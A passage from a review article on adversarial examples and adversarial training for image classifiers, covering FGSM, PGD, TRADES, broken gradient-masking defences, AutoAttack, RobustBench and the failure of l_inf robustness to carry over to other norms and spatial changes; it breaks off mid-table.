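# The limits of adversarial training against norm-bounded attacks, and the search for root causes

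## 2013–2018: Adversarial examples and training against them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would not. In the usual example, an attacker alters the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to notice, and a neural network that labelled the original correctly gives the altered version a different label, often with high confidence. Adversarial training is the most widely used defence. The developer generates such altered inputs while the network is still learning and trains it to label them correctly.

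Most of the research has used image classifiers, which take in a grid of pixel values and return one score per class, and it repeatedly uses the same few image datasets. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks. ImageNet contains larger photographs, usually in a thousand classes.

Adversarial training only partly works. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network correctly labels about 95% of unaltered images but almost none under a strong attack. The first adversarially trained network to hold up under independent testing correctly labeled 87% of unaltered images and roughly 45% under attack. Many researchers have concluded from gaps like this that the method treats a symptom, and have looked for what makes networks so easy to fool.

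### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced adversarial examples to deep learning in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given a correctly labelled image and a wrong label, they searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network output the wrong label, while keeping every pixel within its valid range. A standard optimisation routine found such changes reliably, and on ImageNet they were too small for people to see.

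Random noise is much less effective at fooling a network than deliberately chosen changes. A network still classified about half of MNIST digits correctly when random noise had made them almost unreadable to people, while far smaller chosen changes fooled it every time. An image altered to fool one network also often fooled another with a different architecture, or one trained on a different part of the data. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that each network has its own accidental flaws.

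Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of the space of possible images, which random sampling almost never hits but which are spread so densely that nearly every real image is close to one. They also mixed freshly generated adversarial examples into the training data. This somewhat improved the network's performance on ordinary test images, but searching for adversarial examples was too slow to use in large-scale training.

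### Norms and threat models

Researchers write the altered image as x + δ, where x is the original and δ, the perturbation, lists the change to each pixel value. They cap the size of δ, as measured by a norm. The l_∞ norm is the largest change to any value, ignoring sign. The l_2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l_1 norm is the sum of all the changes, ignoring sign.

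The choice of norm determines which perturbations an attacker can use. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. If an attacker shifts every number by 8/255, about 3% of the range, the picture looks much the same, and the perturbation measures 0.031 in l_∞, 1.74 in l_2 and 96 in l_1. If the attacker changes only one number, from 0 to 1, the perturbation measures 1 in all three norms. A limit of 1 in l_1 or l_2 therefore allows the single large change and forbids the many small ones, while a limit of 8/255 in l_∞ does the reverse.

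The limit is written ε, and an attack that stays within it is called norm-bounded. Researchers usually set ε to 8/255 in l_∞ or 0.5 in l_2 for CIFAR-10, 4/255 in l_∞ for ImageNet, and 0.3 in l_∞ for MNIST, whose images are nearly black and white and stay legible under larger changes.

A threat model states which changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows. A norm and an ε specify only the changes. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the whole network, including its weights. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only send the network inputs and read its outputs, or has to build the attack on a substitute network and hope that it transfers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, distinguishes both settings from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data. Adversarial training may offer no protection against poisoning.

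The same text describes the set of inputs within ε as "a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity". For example, a detailed photograph shifted one pixel to the left looks unchanged, but it is far from the original in all of these norms. Researchers adopted norm bounds because they are simple and precise, and because a small enough ε should not change the true label.

### The linearity explanation

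Researchers initially attributed adversarial examples to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that networks are instead too linear, and that linear behaviour is enough to produce adversarial examples when the input has many dimensions.

A linear model computes a score by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. If no input may change by more than ε, an attacker can raise the score the most by increasing inputs with positive weights by ε and decreasing those with negative weights by ε. Reversing these changes lowers the score by the same amount. The shift equals ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute value of the weights, so it grows with n even though ε stays the same.

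Take 3,072 inputs, as in a CIFAR-10 image, weights that all have size 0.02, and ε = 8/255. The worst-case shift is

3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255 ≈ 1.93.

If the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is only

√3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255 ≈ 0.035.

The chosen change moves the score √3,072, or about 55, times as far as the random one, though it moves no pixel further. Suppose the model converts its score s into a probability with the logistic formula, 1/(1 + e^−s), and gives the correct class a score of 1.5, or a probability of 82%. The random change lowers that probability to 81%. The chosen change lowers it to 39%, and the model gets the image wrong.

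Deep networks are not linear, but designers build them from parts that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that the linear attack should therefore work on them too. Training relies on a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is, and on its gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes. Usually the developer takes the gradient with respect to the weights. An attacker can take it with respect to the pixels, and then needs a single step:

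δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label, L for the loss and ∇ₓ for the gradient with respect to the image. The formula is known as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, FGSM raised the error rate of a shallow linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%. The deeper network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

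FGSM was fast enough to make adversarial training practical. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on the average of the losses on each clean image and its FGSM version, which they recomputed as the weights changed. Error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained networks on images with random noise of the same maximum size added. Those networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial examples, as expected, since the effects of random signs tend to cancel. The adversarially trained network also did slightly better on unaltered digits, but this improvement did not carry over to harder images.

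Linearity explains why attacks fool networks when random noise does not, and why shallow linear models have the same weakness. The success of a linear attack on deep networks is weaker evidence for the explanation, because it shows that linearity is enough to fool them, not that it is their main flaw. Later experiments found that a network trained only on one-step attacks at a large ε can fit those particular perturbations and remain vulnerable to multi-step attacks. A network can therefore stop following the straight-line approximation near its training images and still be fragile.

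### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form it has kept. They began from the guarantee they wanted and wrote it as an optimisation problem:

minimise over θ the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with an allowed perturbation. The developer solves the outer minimization by finding weights that make this worst-case loss as small as possible. If the resulting value were close to zero, no allowed attack could succeed, whatever its method.

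Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which is essentially FGSM repeated in small steps. One round of training works as follows.

1. Take a batch of images and their labels.
2. Move each image to a random starting point within ε of the original.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
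4. Project: wherever a value has left the allowed region, put it back at the edge.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Treat the resulting images as ordinary training data, with their original labels, and update the weights to lower the loss on them.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x_t, y)) ),

where Π is the projection. For the l_∞ norm the projection is trivial. On the 0–255 scale, with ε = 8, a pixel value that starts at 100 may range from 92 to 108. Say the random start puts it at 103 and each step is 2. If the gradient keeps pointing upward, it goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. There it stays unless the gradient changes sign.

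Step 6 needs some justification, since the worst perturbation changes with the weights. Mądry and colleagues appealed to Danskin's theorem. For smooth functions, the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient at the point where the maximum occurs, so the developer can find the worst δ, hold it fixed and update the weights as usual. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because networks are not differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. In the team's experiments, though, the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

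They also tested whether PGD was a strong enough attack. For individual images, they restarted it from 100,000 random points within the allowed region. The runs ended at many points that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. From this, they conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that relies only on gradients.

| Attack on the adversarially trained network | Accuracy, MNIST (ε = 0.3) | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 (ε = 8/255) |
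|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM, one step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD as in training (40 steps; 7 steps) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD tried (100 steps with 20 restarts; 20 steps) | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD on a separately trained copy, then transferred | 95.7% | 64.2% |

The first row of the table gives clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly. The other rows give robust accuracy, the share it labels correctly under a stated attack. MNIST looked nearly solved. On CIFAR-10, the network trained the same way mislabeled more than half of the attacked images, and clean accuracy fell from the 95.2% that the same architecture reached with ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues called the result "still far from satisfactory" and, with some evidence, expected larger networks to improve it. Small MNIST networks that learned easily from clean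 digits gave the same answer for every image after PGD training, and the adversarial loss dropped as the networks grew.

The method is expensive. Every attack step requires a pass forward through the network and a pass back, and only after the last one does the developer update the weights. Ten steps per batch later became common practice on CIFAR-10, which by the reckoning of Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, makes a training iteration nine times as costly as an ordinary one. (An attack step is a little cheaper than a weight update, because it can skip the gradients for the weights.)

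### TRADES and the price in accuracy

In Mądry's objective the network never sees a clean image except by way of its perturbed version, and the developer has no direct control over how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the problem in two. The robust error of a classifier equals its natural error, the share of inputs it gets wrong to begin with, plus its boundary error, the share it gets right but which lie so close to a decision boundary that an allowed perturbation can push them across. Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

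minimise the average of [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ within ε of x of L(f(x), f(x′)) ].

Here f(x) is the network's output. The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second penalises the difference between the network's output on the clean image and its output on the image within the norm bound where the two outputs differ most. The second term doesn't use the correct label y, so developers can also apply it to unlabelled images. The number 1/λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

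Zhang and colleagues measured the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a mid-sized network. Clean accuracy was 91.3% and robust accuracy 26.5% at 1/λ = 0.1, compared with 87.0% and 44.7% at 1/λ = 1, and 81.7% and 50.6% at 1/λ = 5. Each point of robust accuracy gained lowered clean accuracy by about a quarter of a point in the first step and by nearly a full point in the second. A larger network with 1/λ = 6 reached 84.9% clean and 56.6% robust accuracy, while Mądry's model had 47.0% robust accuracy under a comparable attack. Their entry based on TRADES also won a 2018 competition in attack and defence that drew about 2,000 submissions.

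Zhang and colleagues gave a toy case in which the trade-off is unavoidable. Let the input be a number between 0 and 1, and let the correct label alternate between two classes every ε along the line. A perfect classifier makes no natural errors, but an attacker can always push the input into the neighbouring stretch, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that ignores its input has a natural error and a robust error of 50% each. The conflict arises because a perturbation of size ε can change the correct label, whereas for images, ε is kept small so that it should not. The example therefore proves that a conflict can exist, but not that CIFAR-10 contains one. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of published robust models with ordinary ones, finds that the newest are still substantially less accurate than ordinary models, though the gap has narrowed since the early robust models. The gap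 is largest on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

### The broken defences of 2018

Adversarial training was one of many proposed defences, and several others reported better results with less computation. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the nine defences at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, which obscures the gradients that attacks follow without removing the adversarial examples themselves. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly, staying within the threat model that each defence's designers had chosen.

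They found the signal hidden in three ways, and found a way round each.

- Some defences contained an operation with no usable gradient, such as rounding pixel values or compressing the image. The attacker runs the network forward as it is, and on the way back replaces the awkward operation with a smooth stand-in. Since many of these operations return something close to their input, it is often enough to pretend that they do nothing.
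- Others made random changes to the image or the network on every run, so that a gradient from one run was a poor guide to the next. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs.
- A third group passed the image through a long optimisation loop, through which gradients shrink to nothing or blow up. The attacker can search among the loop's possible outputs instead, or again use a stand-in on the way back.

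One defence randomly resized and padded ImageNet pictures. Its designers had dismissed an attack that accounted for many random choices as computationally impossible, but the defence's accuracy under attack fell from 32.8% to zero. PixelDefend, which used a model of natural images to clean up each input before classification, fell from a claimed 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 to 9%.

Thermometer encoding is the most telling case because its designers based it on the linearity explanation. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros (0.66 becomes 1111110000 on a ten-level scale) to make the network's response less linear. It had appeared to give 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by itself and 80% when combined with adversarial training. Attacks that used a smooth approximation of the encoding reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. The combination therefore did worse than Mądry's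 adversarial training alone, which held at 47%. Athalye and colleagues attributed this to the weak attack used in training, which had not prepared the network for stronger ones.

Both defences that did not rely on masking were forms of adversarial training, and Mądry's was the better of the two. It survived partly because it contains no rounding, randomness or extra machinery that could hide a gradient, and because it trains the network against a strong version of the attack that a tester would try first. It also helped that Mądry and colleagues had made only a modest claim, which held up, and had already checked for all the signs of masking that Athalye and colleagues listed, such as one-step attacks that beat many-step ones, black-box attacks that beat white-box ones, and unlimited perturbations that still fail on some images.

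After 2018, few researchers accepted a defence tested only against off-the-shelf attacks. Researchers asked for adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with full knowledge of the finished defence. Adversarial training became the default baseline for other defences and remains so. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that argues for moving beyond norm-bounded changes, still counts min-max training among the most successful defences.

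### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and their results depend on who carries them out. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) looked for a minimum test that anyone could run without tuning.

Plain PGD was not good enough because of its fixed step size, which testers had to guess and often guessed badly, and its usual loss, cross-entropy. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving the attack without a direction to follow. A developer can accidentally cause this by multiplying all the network's scores by a large constant, which doesn't change its decisions. One CIFAR-10 model appeared to have a robust accuracy of 79.7% under an attack that used cross-entropy, but the full set of attacks reduced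 it to 40.2%.

Their test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if it withstands all of them. Two are improved versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve them whenever progress stalls. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a new loss based on the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes. This gap is divided by another gap between scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change the loss. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help. Because it uses no gradients, it serves as a check on gradient masking.

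Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models whose outputs involve no randomness. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for all but one, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight. One model fell from 66.9% to 26.9%, and another from 31.4% to zero. Several defences that had been presented as improvements on Mądry's were weaker than his. Mądry's CIFAR-10 model fell from 47.0% to 44.0%, and TRADES from 56.4% to 53.1%.

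A loss of three points after three years of better attacks is good support for the conjecture that PGD is close to the strongest attack possible using gradients, at least on networks trained against it. On MNIST, however, the strongest single attack on Mądry's network was Square Attack, which does not use gradients. It beat the best gradient-based attack by two points, though Mądry and colleagues had expected attacks without gradients to be weaker.

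*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers using a common test. It runs AutoAttack on each submitted model at the customary values of ε and lists both clean and robust accuracy. According to *VanillaBench*, it is still the most widely used benchmark of its kind in 2026. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under l_∞ attacks has passed 70%.

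The leaderboard's scores are upper bounds on true robust accuracy, the share of images on which no allowed perturbation works. Computing that share exactly is NP-hard even for very small networks, which means that no efficient method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The scores are based only on attacks that have been tried, and a better attack can only lower them. Croce and colleagues therefore invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks and publish the lowest figure that anyone has obtained. The software also flags results that look unreliable.

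They also exclude three kinds of defences: networks without usable gradients, networks with random elements, and networks that run an optimisation loop on each input. Athalye and colleagues had traced masking to these properties, and no standard test handles them reliably. Excluding such defences makes the ranking more reliable, but it also keeps good new ones off the leaderboard. Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small l_p perturbations as a "necessary but not sufficient" form of robustness.

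### Telling a symptom from a cause

A high place on the leaderboard shows that a network resists strong attacks of a specified kind. It leaves open whether the training has removed what made the network fragile or has only covered the region that the test examines. None of these works supplies a criterion for telling the two apart. The working distinction adopted here is therefore not theirs. A defence reaches a cause, as opposed to a symptom, if it meets three conditions:

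1. Its protection extends to changes it was not trained on, such as perturbations in another norm, larger ones, or changes that no norm describes well.
2. Altering the supposed cause alters robustness. If someone proposes that some property of networks makes them fragile, then strengthening that property should make a network easier to fool, and weakening it should make it harder, with as little else as possible changing at the same time.
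3. The gain survives adaptive attack.

The third condition is needed because gradient masking can make an explanation appear to meet either of the other two. Correlation is not enough to meet the second, because fragile networks may share many properties that have nothing to do with their fragility. There may be several causes at once, so a partial gain does not refute a proposed cause, provided the gain is real. The conditions also apply to explanations that start from the data, such as the idea that networks rely on predictive patterns people cannot see.

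Thermometer encoding fails the third condition. It was designed to reduce linearity, a supposed cause of adversarial examples, and robustness rose, but the gain disappeared once attackers took the encoding into account. This does not settle the linearity explanation, because a network can stay close to linear in its later layers however its inputs are encoded. Adversarial training, by contrast, meets the third condition better than any of its 2018 rivals, but Athalye and colleagues already noted that training only on l_∞ perturbations gave limited protection against attacks bounded in other norms.

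## From 2017: Protection against one norm does not carry over to other changes

The defender chooses the norm bound, and an attacker has no reason to stay within it. Within months of Mądry's paper, researchers began testing adversarially trained networks on changes outside the l_∞ limit. Many of these changes fooled the networks, and a few fooled them more easily than they fooled ordinary networks.

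### Attacks in other norms

Mądry's group had released their MNIST network and invited attacks that changed no pixel by more than 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped that limit. They ran an attack that searches for perturbations with small l_1 and l_2 norms on three undefended networks with the same architecture, then tested the resulting images on Mądry's network. At one setting, 94.5% of the images fooled it. The average perturbation measured 34 in l_1 and 0.97 in l_∞, so it typically turned at least one pixel almost completely from black to white or white to black. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.3, which the original rules allow, makes a far larger total change, 235 in l_1.

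Sharma and Chen put no upper limit on the size of the perturbation, so their success rate is weak evidence of robust accuracy at a fixed ε. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a network against l_∞ attacks with Mądry's method, then tested it with attacks limited to 10 in l_1, enough to turn ten pixels from black to white, or 2 in l_2, enough to turn four. The network kept 91.1% accuracy under l_∞ attack, but only 12.1% under l_1 attack and 11.3% under l_2 attack. An undefended network kept 12.4% under l_1 attack and 8.5% under l_2 attack, so l_∞ training gave almost no protection against either.

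The network's first layer explains much of this. Tramèr and Boneh found that Mądry's network had learned filters that give no output until a pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), rises above 0.3 or, in one case, 0.7. An l_∞ attacker with ε = 0.3 can't push a black pixel past the first threshold, so most of the perturbation is blocked, but an l_1 attacker can push a few pixels well past it. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues had already obtained similar l_∞ robustness from an ordinary network by rounding every pixel to black or white. They could evade both networks by rotating a digit 20° before running an l_∞ attack, which the paper presents as a slight extension of the threat model.

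The thresholds also mask gradients. A small change to a black pixel has almost no effect on the output, so the gradients PGD uses don't indicate which pixels to change. Under l_2 attacks, the l_∞-trained network kept 78.1% accuracy against PGD but 14.0% against an attack that uses only the network's final answers. Mądry's network had passed the 2018 checks for masking, but those checks covered only the norm it was trained on.

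Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, also found that Mądry's network was as easy to fool as an undefended one in l_2 and in l_0, the number of changed pixels. They described this as overfitting to l_∞. Tramèr and Boneh thought the word somewhat unfair, since the network does what its developers trained it to do. The disagreement is partly about what to expect from l_∞ training. If it had taught the network to recognise digits more as people do, it should also have helped in the other norms, and on MNIST it mostly did not.

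### Rotations and translations

Norm bounds also leave out most small rotations and shifts. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) lets an attacker rotate images by up to 30° and shift them by up to about 10% of their width and height, which is three pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attacker chooses only an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift, so it can try all 775 combinations on a grid.

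| Network | Unaltered images | Random rotation and shift | Worst on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, l_∞-trained | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, l_∞-trained | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |

On MNIST, l_∞ training made the network much weaker against shifts. Accuracy under the worst shift alone fell from 89.8% to 34.1%, while accuracy under the worst rotation alone hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, the l_∞-trained network did slightly better than the ordinary one, but its accuracy was still only 6%. Cropping doesn't explain the attacks' success, because they also worked on images with a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view.

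Gradient ascent is a poor way to find the most damaging rotation and shift. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 200 steps of it left accuracy at 62.7%, while picking the worst of ten random transformations reduced accuracy to 20.1%. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many local maxima where a gradient-based search gets stuck. Mądry's evidence that PGD finds nearly the worst perturbation therefore does not extend to this threat model.

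Training on rotations and shifts makes networks more robust to them. Engstrom and colleagues drew ten random transformations of each training image and trained on the one with the highest loss, which raised worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 70%. When they also had the network vote over several random transformations of each test image, accuracy reached 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. Clean accuracy barely fell. But the gain came from adding one more known kind of change to the training. When they combined rotations and shifts with l_∞ perturbations, the losses in accuracy roughly added up.

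### Why robustness to different changes can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh proved that training against every kind of change at once, the obvious remedy, cannot benefit any classifier in one simple setting, however much data or computing power its developer has.

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has one strong feature, x₀, which equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean yη, where η = α/√d for some constant α. A single weak feature gives almost no information about the label, but all d together can provide a lot.

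For example, take d = 10,000, α = 3 and p₀ = 0.95, so that η = 0.03. A classifier that uses only x₀ is right 95% of the time. A second classifier adds up the weak features and is right 99.9% of the time, because the sum has mean ±300 and standard deviation 100. An l_∞ attacker with ε = 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06, which moves the mean of the sum from 300 to −300 and makes the second classifier almost always wrong. The same attack does not affect the first classifier, because a shift of 0.06 cannot turn x₀ from +1 to −1. An l_1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip x₀ and fool the first classifier, but can move the sum by only 2, which has almost no effect on the second.

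A cleverer classifier might try to combine the two kinds of feature. The theorem rules this out for an l_∞ limit of 2η and an l_1 limit of 2:

1. Let the l_∞ attacker shift every weak feature by 2η towards the wrong label. The weak features now look exactly as they would if the label were the opposite one, while x₀ is untouched.
2. Let the l_1 attacker flip x₀ and leave the weak features alone.
3. Consider an input whose strong feature points to +1 and whose weak features point to −1. It could be a +1 input after the l_∞ attack or a −1 input after the l_1 attack. The two have the same distribution, so nothing in the input can tell them apart.
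4. Let p be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on such inputs, and q the probability that it answers +1 on the reverse mixture. Its accuracy is ½(1 + p − q) under the l_∞ attack and ½(1 + q − p) under the l_1 attack.

These accuracies always add up to 100%, so the average over the two attacks is 50% at best, which is what a classifier gets by giving the same answer for every input.

Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for l_∞ perturbations and spatial changes. They arranged the features on a grid and let the attacker hide x₀ among the weak features by moving it to one of N positions. The average error is then at least ½ minus a term that shrinks as 1/√N. A shift of up to three pixels in each direction gives N = 49.

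The proof relies on two groups of features, each resistant to only one of the two kinds of attack. Real images may contain features that resist both. Tramèr and Boneh say that their distribution is much simpler than real data and does not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable. Their result extends to other pairs of dual norms besides l_1 and l_∞, but not to l_2, which is its own dual, so it gives no reason to expect an equally sharp conflict between l_2 and l_∞.

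### Training on several norms at once

Tramèr and Boneh then measured the conflict on images. For each training image, they generated one adversarial example per kind of attack and trained either on all of them or only on the one with the highest loss. The table gives robust accuracy on MNIST. "Worst of the three" counts an image as correct only if the network withstands all three attacks.

| Trained against | l_∞ (0.3) | l_1 (10) | l_2 (2) | Worst of the three |
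|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| l_∞ | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| l_1 | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| l_2 | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| The highest-loss attack on each image | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

The network in the last row scored 52.4% in the last column. It could have reached 71.8%, the score of the specialist in the hardest norm, if robustness in one norm did not reduce robustness in the others. Gradient masking was part of the reason for the gap, since this network had again learned thresholds that blocked l_∞ perturbations and hid the signal for the l_1 and l_2 attacks used in training. PGD-based training can therefore teach a network to mask gradients, a problem researchers had thought it avoided.

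The conflict was milder on CIFAR-10, with ε = 4/255 in l_∞ and about 7.8 in l_1. The network trained only against l_∞ attacks scored 71.0% against them but 16.4% against l_1 attacks. The network trained only against l_1 attacks scored 66.2% against them and 53.4% against l_∞ attacks. A third network, trained on the worse of the two attacks for each image, withstood both on 61.1% of images, about five points below the best possible figure of 66.2%. It also correctly classified every adversarial example in its training set. Tramèr and Boneh suspected that it had memorised these examples because training could not find features that resisted both attacks.

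A network trained on two kinds of change can still be vulnerable to a mixture of them. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker use part of the budget on a rotation and shift, and the rest on an l_∞ perturbation. For networks trained on both, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing l_1 and l_∞ perturbations on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Such a mixture gives the attacker no advantage against a linear classifier, and networks are close to linear near their training images.

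The compute needed for training grows in proportion to the number of attacks, and developers have to list the attacks in advance. Schott and colleagues tried to avoid needing a list. They trained a separate generative model for each MNIST digit and classified each image as the digit whose model fit it best. They reported leading results in l_0, l_2 and l_∞, but Tramèr and Boneh pointed out that no single version did well in both l_2 and l_∞.

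### Changes that a network ought to notice

Besides changing their answer when they should not, networks can fail to change it when an attacker alters what the image really shows. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) found that networks trained to be robust within a norm bound were more prone to this second failure than undefended ones.

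*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change. Robust networks still classify it as a 3. To find such changes automatically, Tramèr and colleagues took a digit, searched the training set for the closest image of a different digit after small rotations and shifts, and copied over only as much of the difference as they needed. They then asked people to label the results, and counted a change as successful if more than 70% agreed on a new label.

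At the usual l_∞ limit of 0.3, people gave a different label to 21% of the automatically altered digits and 26% of the digits the researchers altered by hand. At ε = 0.4, the figures rose to 37% and 88%. The assumption that no allowed perturbation changes the true label is therefore false for a sizeable share of MNIST images.

This undermines even mathematical guarantees. One network came with a proof that, for 87% of test digits, no l_∞ perturbation of up to 0.4 could change its answer from the original label. Tramèr and colleagues altered digits within that limit, some automatically and some by hand. The network agreed with people on 60% of the automatically altered digits and 12% of the hand-altered ones, close to the 10% expected from random guessing. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed only that the network would keep the original label, which was now wrong for many of these images.

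Changing ε does not solve the problem. Suppose that the nearest image with a different true label lies at distance ε* from the original. A network that is robust only up to ε* may still misclassify images that lie further away but show the same thing, such as a shifted copy. If its robustness extends beyond ε*, it must mislabel the image at ε*. Avoiding both errors would require a measure of distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues show that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because a program could then label any image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour in a set with one example per class.

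How much this matters outside MNIST depends on ε. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, which took an l_2 change of 19, while tests on ImageNet usually allow about 3. They chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks withstood large perturbations, and they expected the same conflict on other datasets once robustness improved. Bartoldson and colleagues later found that people no longer see the original class in some CIFAR-10 images attacked at ε = 8/255.

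### Whether norm balls are the right problem

Someone who wants to get a banned picture past an automatic filter can crop it, tilt it or put a frame around it, and gains nothing by keeping each pixel within 8/255 of the original. Gilmer and colleagues made this kind of objection in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), arguing that real attackers are rarely confined to a norm ball, the set of inputs within ε of the original. They said researchers who justify a set of attack rules on security grounds should therefore describe at least one plausible system and attacker to which the rules apply. An honest attempt, even a rough outline, would be enough, but they considered this the bare minimum.

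Researchers who use norm bounds usually reply that a small, precise problem has to be solved before a large, vague one. It is easy to check whether a perturbation stays within ε, but nobody can specify the set of all images that a person would still call a frog. Tramèr and colleagues, though critical of norm bounds, say that researchers adopted them "to enable concrete progress". The reply also has some logic, since a network that fails against small l_∞ changes is also insecure against an attacker who can make any change.

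This justifies using norm balls as a test that a secure network has to pass, but not training for that test above all else. The MNIST networks got better at the test while getting worse at handling shifts and at detecting when a 3 had become a 5. The reply would be stronger if progress in one norm regularly brought progress elsewhere, and by 2026 there was enough data to check whether it did.

### Unforeseen attacks and tests across norms

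One way to check this is to test models on attacks left out of training. Kang and colleagues (2019) did this with norms on ImageNet and, according to Tramèr and Boneh, found that networks trained on l_∞, l_1 or l_2 perturbations were not robust to the other kinds. Kaufmann and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to unforeseen distortions that norm bounds do not describe. A third benchmark, MultiRobustBench (2023), tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. According to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a literature review and testing tool by an independent researcher, the results showed that average robustness had improved, but that accuracy was below random guessing when the attacker could choose the worst attack. In Talluri's own tests of leading CIFAR-10 models, worst-case robustness was 23.5 percentage points below the average.

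Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, provide the most detailed comparison. They attacked 30 published models in four norms, regardless of which norm each model was trained against. Here are some of their CIFAR-10 results at the usual limits.

| Trained against | l_1 (12) | l_2 (0.5) | l_∞ (8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_∞, first in the l_∞ ranking | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
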